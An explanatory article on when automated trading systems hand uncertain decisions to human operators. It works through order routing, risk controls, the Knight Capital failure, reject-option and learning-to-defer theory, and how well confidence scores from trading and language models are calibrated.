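# Human deferral in automated trading: sending uncertain decisions to operators and testing in simulation first

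## What does it mean for a trading system to hand a decision to a person?

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other financial instruments. The programs make some or all of the decisions a human trader used to make: whether to trade, when, at what price and in what quantity. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) write in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. Almost all of that business is now electronic. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, treats professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

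People are still involved in automated trading, and deferral is one way to keep them involved. The system trades by itself in most cases and passes the uncertain ones to an operator, who may be a trader, a risk officer or the account holder. EU law still counts this as algorithmic trading, even if a trader must authorise every order. Whether deferral makes sense depends on which decision the operator receives and how long it can wait. A single order involves several decisions, some of which can wait for days and others for less than a millisecond.

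### The market an order enters

For each instrument, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists traders' offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. An offer with a price limit is called a limit order. When a new order arrives, the exchange's computer matches it with the best-priced offer on the other side, taking the oldest first if several have the same price.

If the highest bid for a share is $99.98 and the lowest offer is $100.02, the spread is the difference of four cents, or about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the price. This is realistic, since Aquilina and colleagues measured an average cost of just over 3 basis points for large British companies in 2015. Market makers are firms that post both bids and offers and earn the spread when they buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age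 of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms, whose programs post and cancel orders in fractions of a second, had taken over this work on most venues by the late 2000s.

Suppose a trading system decides to buy 1,000 shares at the quoted price of $100.02. The order book has 300 shares on offer at that price, 500 at $100.05 and 200 at $100.10. Buying all of them at once costs $100,051, which is $31 more than expected, or 3.1 cents a share. This gap between the price expected when the decision was made and the price obtained is called slippage. In a more liquid market, where a trader can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much, all 1,000 shares might have been on offer at $100.02.

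Slippage of $31 per trade adds up. Suppose the system has $100,000 of capital and, fifty times a year, puts all of it into this share and then sells out. Over those hundred trades it loses $3,100, or 3.1 percent of its capital. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If the strategy would earn 10 percent a year without slippage, with a risk-free rate of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percent, its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Slippage lowers the return to 6.9 percent and the ratio to (6.9 − 4) / 12, or about 0.24.

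Asking a person can add to slippage because the market moves while the person reads. If the lowest offers rise by ten cents in that time, the 1,000 shares cost another $100, more than three times what the thin book cost. The price may also fall, in which case the delay saves money. But when a system buys because it predicts a rise, delay should cost money on average if the system's predictions are any good.

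### From signal to exchange

The order begins as a signal, which combines a model's prediction, such as that the share will rise by half a percent over two days, with a confidence score that ranks how likely the prediction is to be right. The signal becomes an order only after a second step turns it into a position size, based on the firm's capital and what it already holds.

*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the rest of the route for large investors. The portfolio manager's order goes into an order management system, which tracks positions and cash and applies compliance rules. It then passes to an execution management system, from which the trading desk sends it to a broker. The broker's algorithm splits this "parent order" into many small "child orders" and sends them to exchanges and other venues. Reports of completed trades return by the same route.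 Before the algorithm starts, the desk can set a price beyond which it must not trade and a maximum share of market volume. While it runs, a trader with suitable software can watch the parent order, the child orders and the completed trades.

Pre-trade checks occur at several points along this route. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends limits on the size of an order, on the position a trader may build up within a day and on how far an order's price may be from the market price. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) explains that the trader, the broker and the exchange can each apply the same kind of limit, because each has a different risk to guard against.

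| Stage | What the program settles | Question for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Direction of the price, with a confidence score | Is this prediction believable today? |
| Position size | How much to buy or sell | Is this too much to stake on one share? |
| Parent order | Price limit, timing, choice of algorithm | Should the order go out, and on these terms? |
| Pre-trade checks | Whether the order breaks a limit | Should a blocked order go out after all? |
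| Execution algorithm | Size, price and venue of each child order | Continue, pause or change the instructions? |
| Exchange | Which orders trade with each other | None for completed trades; the operator can only cancel what is left |

The parent order is the last stage at which an operator can reject a trade without affecting the market. Beason and Wahal studied the complete records of four standard algorithms at one large broker, covering 961 institutions and $675 billion of intended trades between 2012 and 2016. Within ten seconds, child orders priced to trade at once moved quotes by about 2 basis points, and even passive ones, which joined the queue and might never trade, moved them by 0.84. An operator who halts an order halfway has therefore already incurred some trading cost, and other traders may have noticed the order.

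### Deferral and the other ways to stop a trade

Suppose the model gives the 1,000-share purchase a confidence score of 0.56, and the firm has set a threshold of 0.60 below which the system must not act alone. Because the score is too low, the system can either drop the signal without consulting anyone, which is abstention, or send the proposal to an operator, which is deferral.

Blocks and kill switches work on orders, regardless of the score behind them. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override. If the firm set one at 800 shares, for example, the purchase would go ahead only after the trader confirmed it. Traders can confirm too easily, as one did at Citigroup in 2022 by dismissing the warnings on a mistaken order. A hard block, perhaps at 5,000 shares, is a limit that the trader cannot override. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017),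 which sets the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, lets a firm release a particular blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. This is much like deferral, since a person decides about a single order, but the order goes to that person because of its size rather than because a prediction is doubtful.

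A kill switch cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. In *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to firms, the regulator ESMA accepted that the switch may consist of several systems and procedures, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw every order or any chosen part of them. FIA uses the term more broadly, for a control that also blocks new orders, sometimes with an exception for those that reduce risk. It regards the switch as a last resort that calls for human judgement, and wants both the trader and the person responsible for risk to be able to operate it. Neither version reverses completed trades, so the firm still owns anything it bought by mistake.

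Deferral should not replace these cruder controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that on August 1, 2012, a fault in the order router of the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. The fault occurred after any decision about whether to trade, so no confidence threshold on the original orders would have caught it. A check that compared the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order could have caught it.

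### Approving trades and watching a system

People use "human oversight" of trading to describe two different jobs. In the first, called "human in the loop", an operator approves each trade before it goes out. In the second, called "human on the loop", the system trades by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or away, trading stops in the first arrangement but continues in the second.

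Knight's case was of the second kind. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error, according to the SEC's announcement of the case. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, nobody acted on them, and the router started trading.

European rules are more specific about monitoring. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of nearly 1,500 executions a second, more than 7,000 trades could go through in that time. Someone would still have to read the alert, believe it and act on it.

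With deferral, the operator approves a small share of decisions and supervises the rest, so the designer has to decide what happens to a deferred order if the operator doesn't respond. If the order lapses after, say, ten minutes, an unanswered deferral becomes an abstention. If it goes ahead after ten minutes, the operator has only a veto, which is closer to supervising than to approving.

### How long a decision can wait

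Market making requires some of the fastest decisions. When the price of US stock index futures jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares elsewhere are suddenly too cheap. The sellers' programs try to cancel those offers before other firms' programs can buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to be processed wins. Aquilina and colleagues studied these races in nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute, worth about £2 on average. An operator could not react in time, and £2 would hardly cover the cost of asking one.

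The trading systems and data feeds involved in these races run at a similar speed. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of the data feed for Nasdaq-100 futures at the Chicago exchange operator CME. High-frequency systems take between a few microseconds and a few tens of microseconds to process each data packet, and in a burst the exchange sends one about every 7.5 microseconds. At that rate, it could send about 33,000 packets in the roughly quarter of a second a person needs to press a button after seeing a light change.

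An operator here can set limits in advance, watch the system, and shut it down. European rules also require the trading system to switch itself off after a fixed number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Because the system has already stopped, that person has time to decide whether it is safe to restart, but the system can't trade in the meantime.

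Execution is slower when measured by the parent order. In Beason and Wahal's data, the average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes. A five-minute review before the start would take up 6 percent of that time, which is acceptable for an unusually large or doubtful order. The 2.3 million parent orders produced over 300 million child orders, more than 130 each, or about one every 39 seconds if they were evenly spaced. A trader with twenty parent orders running would have to judge a child order about every two seconds. An operator can therefore sensibly decide about the parent order but must leave the child orders to the algorithm, subject to limits. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reports that traders do not expect AI agents to replace them soon.

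Portfolio decisions, such as whether to hold a share or how much to keep in cash, typically play out over days or longer. An operator has time to read the news, look at the model's inputs and consult a colleague. A fund that rebalances every week can leave a doubtful purchase until the next morning, and the only risk is that the price moves overnight. Case-by-case deferral is best suited to slow decisions like these. It also works for parent orders that run over an hour or more, but it can't be used for market making at any threshold.

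### Why simulation comes first

Finding the right threshold and number of operators by trial and error in live trading can be expensive. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute its router ran. By the time it stopped the orders, it held unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and a kill switch pressed at that point would have removed none of them. Smaller errors can also affect the market, because an order can move prices before it trades.

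Simulation lets a firm make such errors without losing money on them. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Many tested algorithms in simulation before release, some against invented scenarios and others against past periods of market stress. Good practice was then to send small pilot trades to the real market and examine them closely before allowing more.

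Public market data also doesn't show how quickly a given trader acted after reaching a decision. *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (2020) therefore used a simulated market to measure how delay affects a trader's returns. It quotes Irene Aldridge, who wrote a guide to high-frequency trading, as saying that even a second of human hesitation can substantially reduce a high-frequency trading system's profits. A firm that plans to defer decisions needs to measure this effect for its own strategy, using the delays its operators actually cause, before it decides which orders to hold back for them.

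## When should the system trade, stay out or ask?

The threshold of 0.60 in the earlier example follows from what a trade can win, what it can lose and what it costs. Suppose a trade wins 10 basis points if the model has the direction right and loses 10 if it has it wrong, and the spread and slippage cost 2 in both cases. The firm then gains 8 or loses 12. If p is the chance that the model is right, trading is worth

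8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12

basis points on average, while staying out is worth zero. Trading is therefore better when p is above 0.60. The 1,000-share purchase, with a score of 0.56, would lose 0.8 basis points on average, so the system should not make it alone. (This treats the confidence score as a true probability, although raw scores often need correcting first.) Whether to drop the purchase or ask about it also depends on the person who would answer.

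### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the general rule for when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a refusal carries a penalty of c, and a right answer carries none. If the most likely answer is right with probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. Refusing is better when 1 − p is greater than c, which means p is less than 1 − c. Because one case does not affect the next, choosing the option with the lower average penalty each time also gives the lowest total penalty on average.

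The trading threshold is an instance of this rule. Compared with the best outcome, a gain of 8, a correct trade costs nothing, a wrong one costs 20 and staying out costs 8. Dividing these costs by 20, so that a wrong trade costs 1, gives c = 0.4 and a threshold of 1 − 0.4 = 0.60, as before. Chow assumed that all errors carry the same loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give a version for unequal losses, in which the classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and refuses to answer if that loss is greater than c.

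With two possible answers, the system declines to answer when the probability falls in a middle range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. With c = 0.4, a trading system buys if the chance of a rise is above 0.60, sells if it is below 0.40 and otherwise stays out. It buys whether the chance is 0.65 or 0.95, so the model's estimate only has to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

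The band widens as trading becomes more expensive. Each extra basis point of cost raises the buying threshold by 0.05, so if a thin market raises the cost from 2 to 4 basis points, the system should buy only when p is above 0.70. A firm that left its threshold at 0.60 would make some trades that lose money on average.

Some firms will find it hard to estimate the cost of a refusal. They could instead set the error rate they will accept and trade as often as that allows, or set the coverage they want and minimise errors at that level. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system ranks cases by expected loss, acts on those below a cut-off and refuses those above it.

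All of this relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A trading firm could likewise set separate thresholds for buying and selling if its model is overconfident in one direction.

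Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell reported a related problem in a 1972 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. If a system's probabilities are correct, you can calculate its error rate from the share of cases it refuses at each threshold, without knowing the outcomes. But when the model's parameters were themselves estimates, this method underestimated the error rate.

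### An expert who can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns every refusal the same cost. A constant cost suits abstention, because staying out earns zero whoever the operator is. With deferral, the operator decides, and may decide badly. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) criticise constant costs for this reason in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*. They suggest that one natural choice is a fixed fee for each consultation plus a penalty whenever the expert is wrong.

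*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) began the field that studies this problem, learning to defer. Its model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks but may also be biased or inconsistent. Training minimises the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the decision-maker's loss on the others. If the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, the problem is the same as Chow's.

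Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence alone would pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should predict despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error costs the same. For a case x, let p(x) be the chance that the model's best answer is right and h(x) the chance that the expert's answer is right. The system should defer when

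p(x) ≤ h(x).

If consulting the expert carries a fee c(x), measured in units of one error, the condition becomes p(x) ≤ h(x) − c(x). Both p(x) and h(x) are chances for this particular case, so an operator's average record isn't enough. An operator who is right 70 percent of the time overall might be right 80 percent of the time after company news and 55 percent on a quiet afternoon.

A low score can therefore justify abstention but does not by itself justify deferral, because it shows that p is low but not what h is. For example, a score could be 0.56 because the price is mostly noise that day, in which case the operator will probably do no better than the model and the firm pays for a second guess. It could also be 0.56 because the model has no data on a takeover announced ten minutes ago, in which case the operator can read the announcement and may well know better.

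To estimate h, a firm needs records of its operators' decisions on past cases, and collecting these takes up the operators' time. On several classification datasets, the method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) achieved similar accuracy with less than 40 percent of the expert answers usually needed for training.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue against training the predictor first and adding deferral later. A simple model can't fit every kind of case, and if trained alone it will use part of its limited capacity on cases the expert would have handled. In their constructed example, a straight-line classifier trained on two groups classifies neither accurately. The expert is perfect on one group, so the best system trains the classifier only on the other. They tested their method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated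 experts. Madras and colleagues used semi-synthetic data. Neither paper tested trading decisions.

### The same trade with an operator

Suppose the operator looks at the case afresh, chooses to buy or sell, and is right 70 percent of the time on cases like this one. The trade is then worth 20 × 0.70 − 12 = 2 basis points. If the operator's time costs 0.5 basis points, asking is worth 1.5. That is better than staying out, whatever the model's score, and better than letting the system trade when 20p − 12 is less than 1.5, that is, when p is below 0.675.

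The threshold for trading alone has risen from 0.60 to 0.675 because trading must now be worth more than asking the operator, not just more than staying out. The new threshold depends heavily on the operator's skill. Asking is better than staying out only if the operator is right more than 62.5 percent of the time on these cases. At 58 percent, asking is worth −0.9, so the system should drop a doubtful signal.

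Delay can remove the benefit of asking, even when the operator is good. Suppose half the price move has happened by the time the operator answers. The trade can then win or lose only 5 basis points, but it still costs 2. With 70 percent accuracy, it is worth 5 × 0.70 − 5 × 0.30 − 2 = 0, and the cost of consulting the operator lowers this to −0.5. Since staying out is worth zero, the system should never ask, and the threshold for trading returns to 0.60.

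| Chance the model is right | Trade now | Stay out | Ask, immediate answer | Ask, half the move gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

*Average value in basis points.*

More generally, if a fraction f of the move remains, asking is worth 4f − 2.5, which is positive only when f exceeds 0.625. If the remaining move halves every ten minutes, the operator has just under seven minutes to reply. Watching the price in the meantime might make the operator more accurate, but once half the move has gone, they would have to be right 75 percent of the time to break even.

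The basic formulations of learning to defer have no separate term for delay. DeSalvo and colleagues mention that an expert's cost may include delay, and in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) the cost of deferring varies because the experts have limited capacity.

A firm might also give the operator less freedom, and let them only approve or reject the system's proposal. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, distinguish this arrangement from one in which a router assigns each case to either the person or the machine. Suppose the operator approves 70 percent of the trades that would win and 30 percent of those that would lose, answers at once, and costs 1.5 to consult. Asking is then worth

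0.7 × 8p − 0.3 × 12(1 − p) − 1.5 = 9.2p − 5.1.

The system should therefore stay out when p is below about 0.55, ask when it is between 0.55 and 0.64, and trade when it is higher. It shouldn't ask below the lower limit because an operator who can't take the other side of the trade has little to gain from reviewing a bad proposal.

### Large orders and small ones

Whether the system should ask an operator about a doubtful signal depends on the size of the order. The operator's time costs roughly the same for any order, so if it costs 0.5 basis points on an order of $100,000, it costs about $5 on an order of any size. The 2 basis points that the operator can earn by taking a side are worth $2,000 on an order of $10 million but only $4 on one of $20,000. For orders below $25,000, asking costs more than it earns, so the system should drop the signal without asking.

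A large order may need review even if the model is confident, because the confidence score covers only the direction of the price. The quantity may be wrong, a data feed may be out of date, or the company may have just published bad news. Suppose one order in a thousand has such a fault, each fault costs 5 percent of the order's value, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them. Reviewing a $10 million order then saves $400 on average and costs $5 in reviewer time. Reviewing a $20,000 order saves only 80 cents on average, which doesn't cover the $5 even when added to the $4 from a better forecast.

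The large order should therefore go to a person even when p is 0.90, but the small one should not, even when p is 0.56. This means a firm needs a trigger based on the money at risk as well as a confidence threshold. At 0.90 the reviewer should check for faults and leave the forecast to the model, which is more accurate than a person who is right 70 percent of the time. The review also has to be quick, because the remaining $395 of benefit is about 0.4 basis points of the order. The model forecasts a move of 8 basis points in the firm's favour, so the review costs more than it saves once the firm has missed about 5 percent of that move.

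### Review costs and expert errors in recent research

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to rule out possible answers. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it defers to a human reviewer. The cost of deferring is the review fee plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

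The highest fee worth paying for each review is the reduction in the average cost of automatic errors per case, divided by the share of cases deferred. For example, if deferring 20 percent of cases lowers that average from 0.50 to 0.30, a review by someone who makes no mistakes is worth up to 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.

Singh and colleagues ran their tests on 15 public datasets, on subjects such as credit default, card fraud, hospital readmission and truck failures, but not trading. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, raising the cost of a missed case from 5 to 50 increased the break-even review fee from 0.82 to 4.35, which supports spending more on review where the possible loss is larger. Deferral saved money only if reviewers were wrong less than 18 percent of the time. That limit depends on the costs chosen. In the trading example, an operator who takes a side and answers at once can be wrong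 up to 37.5 percent of the time.

The size of the saving is uncertain. With a review fee of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.313 per case, 39 percent less than the 0.510 for a threshold rule that never defers. Elsewhere in the paper, that rule's cost is 0.340, which would reduce the saving to 8 percent, although the rule's cost should not depend on the review fee. Their summary of results also reports that the method defers 72 percent of cases on average, which would leave operators with most of the work. They propose a penalty for time spent in a queue but don't include it in their experiments.

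An expert who is often wrong may still be worth asking if the errors follow a pattern. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Removing that bias makes its forecasts useful. The paper's system learns such corrections as it runs, and asks an expert when it estimates that the corrected answer will reduce the loss by more than the fee for asking. On four streams of test data, its combined losses and fees were lower than those of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

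A trading firm could use the same method to correct for an operator who is always too pessimistic. But the method assumes that asking does not affect the outcome. In trading, part of the price move may be over before the operator answers, so the fee would have to include the cost of waiting.

The operator's accuracy also depends on the information they receive. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) therefore have the system choose both the expert and any extra information to buy for that expert, to minimize expected loss plus fees. They tested this on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and another dataset called Sensitive, again outside trading. A trading firm could compare expected loss plus fees with and without a news search to decide whether to pay for one before sending an order to the operator.

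### When nobody answers

Madras and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, assume that the expert always answers. A trader may not, so a trading system also needs a default action for unanswered orders.

The default for unanswered orders affects whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose that, for the purchase with p = 0.56, the operator takes a side and replies immediately half the time and otherwise never replies. Consultation costs 0.5 basis points whether or not the operator replies. If unanswered orders lapse, asking is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 basis points. If they go ahead, the unanswered half lose 0.8 each, and asking is worth only 0.1. Letting these orders through is a poor default because the system expected to lose money on them, which is why it deferred them. Even if unanswered orders lapse, asking is not worthwhile when the operator replies less than a quarter of the time.

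| Default | What the system does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Drops the order | The firm misses a good trade, or keeps a position it should have closed |
| Hold | Keeps the order waiting and leaves the position unchanged | The price moves, and a late approval releases an outdated order |
| Reduce | Sends a smaller order or sells part of the position | The firm sells at a poor price, perhaps after a false alarm |
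| Hedge | Takes an offsetting position, such as selling index futures against shares | The two prices move apart, and the firm pays to open and close a second position |

Cancelling is usually the safest default for a new purchase because it leaves the firm's position unchanged, but it can be the most dangerous default for an order that would reduce risk. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of a falling share, the system asks an operator whether to sell, and nobody replies. If the share falls another 5 percent, cancelling or holding costs the firm $50,000. Selling half before that drop would have limited the loss to $25,000 plus slippage, but if the price had recovered instead, the firm would have missed half the gain.

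How much a hedge recovers depends on why the share fell. If the whole market drops by 2 percent, selling $1 million of index futures recovers $20,000 of the $50,000 loss. If the cause is bad news about the company and the market doesn't move, the hedge recovers nothing.

If the system holds an order while waiting for the operator, it should recalculate the trade at the current price before acting on a late approval, and cancel the order if it no longer expects a profit. In the earlier example, waiting until half the move had gone turned an expected gain of 1.5 basis points into a loss of 0.5. Reducing or hedging a position is also a trade, and nobody approves it at the time, so the firm has to set maximum sizes for these trades in advance and simulate cases where the operator doesn't reply.

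## How is confidence measured, and does trading only on confident predictions pay?

The rules for trading, staying out and asking an operator all depend on p, the chance that the model is right about a particular trade. A firm can't observe p, only whether the price later rose or fell, so it has to estimate p from something the model produces and check the estimates against many past trades.

A firm that wants to trade only its best tenth of signals needs a score that ranks signals correctly. A firm with a fixed threshold, such as the 0.60 in the earlier example, also needs the scores to match actual win rates, so that trades scored at 0.60 win 60 percent of the time. Some scores are good at ranking signals but bad at predicting win rates, or the reverse.

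### Scores from a single model

Most classifiers give each possible answer a positive number, and the numbers add up to 1. If "up" gets 0.56 and "down" gets 0.44, the model predicts a rise, and the top class probability, 0.56, can be used as its confidence score. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue that a score used for selecting cases only has to put them in the right order, in response to critics who object that these numbers are not real probabilities.

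They compared the top class probability with a confidence score based on dropout, in which a network processes the same input many times with random units switched off. The more the results vary, the lower the confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate on the 60 percent of images with the highest scores was 10 percent using the top class probability and more than 20 percent using dropout. On two smaller image collections, the methods did about equally well.

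A model can also be trained to abstain. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has the model divide one unit of money between the possible answers and a reserve, which it keeps. Each unit placed on the right answer returns o. Training maximises the average logarithm of the total afterwards. With two answers, betting on the likelier one is worthwhile only if its probability is above 1/o, so a payoff of 1.67 gives a threshold of 0.60. The idea comes from portfolio theory, but the paper tested it on images rather than markets.

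### Scores from several models

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, and the more they disagree, the lower the confidence. This measure works only if the models make different mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In calm markets, when all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were buys 97 percent of the time.

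The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. For three models with error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent models is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), which is 1.03 here. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, while three independent models, each as accurate as these, would have reached 64.9 percent. A firm that treated unanimity as high confidence would have traded on nearly every signal, with about the accuracy of one model.

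Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Marcos López de Prado introduced this idea as meta-labeling, and *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) applies it to price forecasts. The first model predicts the direction, the second estimates whether that prediction is reliable, and the system trades only if the estimated reliability is high enough. The second model can use inputs that help predict reliability but not direction, such as recent volatility. It should learn from the first model's predictions on data that model did not train on, because otherwise the first model will seem more accurate than it is.

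### Scores from a language model

*Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) compares several more confidence scores, taken from language models given news about Nasdaq-100 companies. A program can ask the model for a confidence number from 0 to 100, or read the probabilities the model assigned to the words "UP" and "DOWN". It can also ask the model whether its own answer is true, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

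The raw word probabilities were almost useless, giving a confidence of about 0.97 to predictions that were right only 50 to 52 percent of the time. Asking the question five times did not help either, because all five answers agreed on 96 to 98 percent of the days on which a company had news. Both models in this comparison were small (7 and 9 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better. But a model can repeat the same mistake in every answer, just as the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake.

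### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal used to decide when to defer, produces a set of answers instead of a score. In its common "split" form, the firm sets aside some past cases that the model did not train on. For each case, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It then picks a cut-off so that about 90 percent of these values are at or below it. With 99 past cases, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value.

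If the cut-off is 0.58, the set for a new trade includes every direction with a probability of at least 0.42. With a forecast of 0.56 up and 0.44 down, the set includes both directions, so the system abstains or asks an operator. With a forecast of 0.65 up and 0.35 down, the set includes only "up", so the system trades.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, a 2026 account of the method, gives the standard guarantee that the set contains the right answer at least 90 percent of the time if the past and new cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate. But market data often aren't exchangeable, because swapping a calm month with a crisis can change the joint probability.

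Even when the guarantee holds, the error rate on trades can be higher than the rate across all cases. A set that contains both directions is always right, so all the errors fall on the single-answer sets, which are the ones the system trades. If 75 percent of sets contain both directions, errors on 10 percent of all cases would mean errors on 40 percent of trades, the break-even rate in the earlier example. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) examines the use of conformal prediction to refuse doubtful cases. A firm that uses conformal prediction this way should check the error rate on single-answer sets separately.

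Operators may also find the sets unhelpful. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set does not show how credible each answer in it is. An operator who receives "up or down" learns only that the system could not decide, so the system should also send the probabilities.

### Calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions:

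| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 600 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The calibration error is (600 × 0.03 + 300 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 0.063. Even this small error makes the strategy lose money. With a threshold of 0.60, the system makes the 400 trades in the lower two rows. If the confidence scores were right, the earlier formula of 20p − 12 gives an average gain of 1 basis point on each of the 300 trades in the first of these rows and 3 on each of the 100 in the second. In fact, the 300 trades lose an average of 1 basis point each, and the 100 break even.

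The firm can correct the scores by replacing 0.65 with 0.55, and so on. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In this example, no group has a corrected score above 0.60, so the system stops trading, which prevents the loss without improving any prediction.

Singh and Rezaeimanesh used temperature scaling to reduce the error of the word probabilities from about 0.47 to between 0.03 and 0.04. The scaling did not change the order of the cases, so a rule that trades the top tenth would have picked the same trades before and after.

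A confidence score can also have a low calibration error and still be useless for choosing between trades. A model that always reports 0.52 and is right 52 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but it gives every trade the same score.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Several recent studies measured calibration on markets or forecasting questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from the same exchange. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), models read news about S&P 500 companies, with the names removed, and predicted how the shares would perform over five days. The three commercial models in that study came out in October 2026 and return probabilities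 instead of text.

| Study | Predictions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Kalshi events | 0.041 to 0.067 for five selected models; 0.069 for market prices |
| Nel | Kalshi questions | 0.120 to 0.395 for five models |
| Singh and Rezaeimanesh | Next-day direction of Nasdaq-100 shares | About 0.47 for raw word probabilities; 0.03 to 0.04 after correction |
| Dehkordi and colleagues | Five-day moves of S&P 500 shares | 0.209 to 0.361 for commercial models; 0.057 for a model trained on the task |

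The commercial models were overconfident about shares. Short-term share moves are close to a coin toss, so strong confidence about them is almost always unjustified. Temperature scaling, fitted on data from an earlier quarter, reduced one model's calibration error from 0.260 to 0.155, which is still too high to rely on a fixed confidence threshold. The specially trained model had a low calibration error only because its probabilities hardly differed from the average frequencies of rises and falls.

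Nel's highest figure is probably too high. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions, even though most answers were "no". It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer instead. If so, its average confidence was 80.1 percent and its accuracy 65.3 percent, so it was still overconfident by about 15 points. A trading firm could make the same mistake if its prompt doesn't make clear which probability the model should give.

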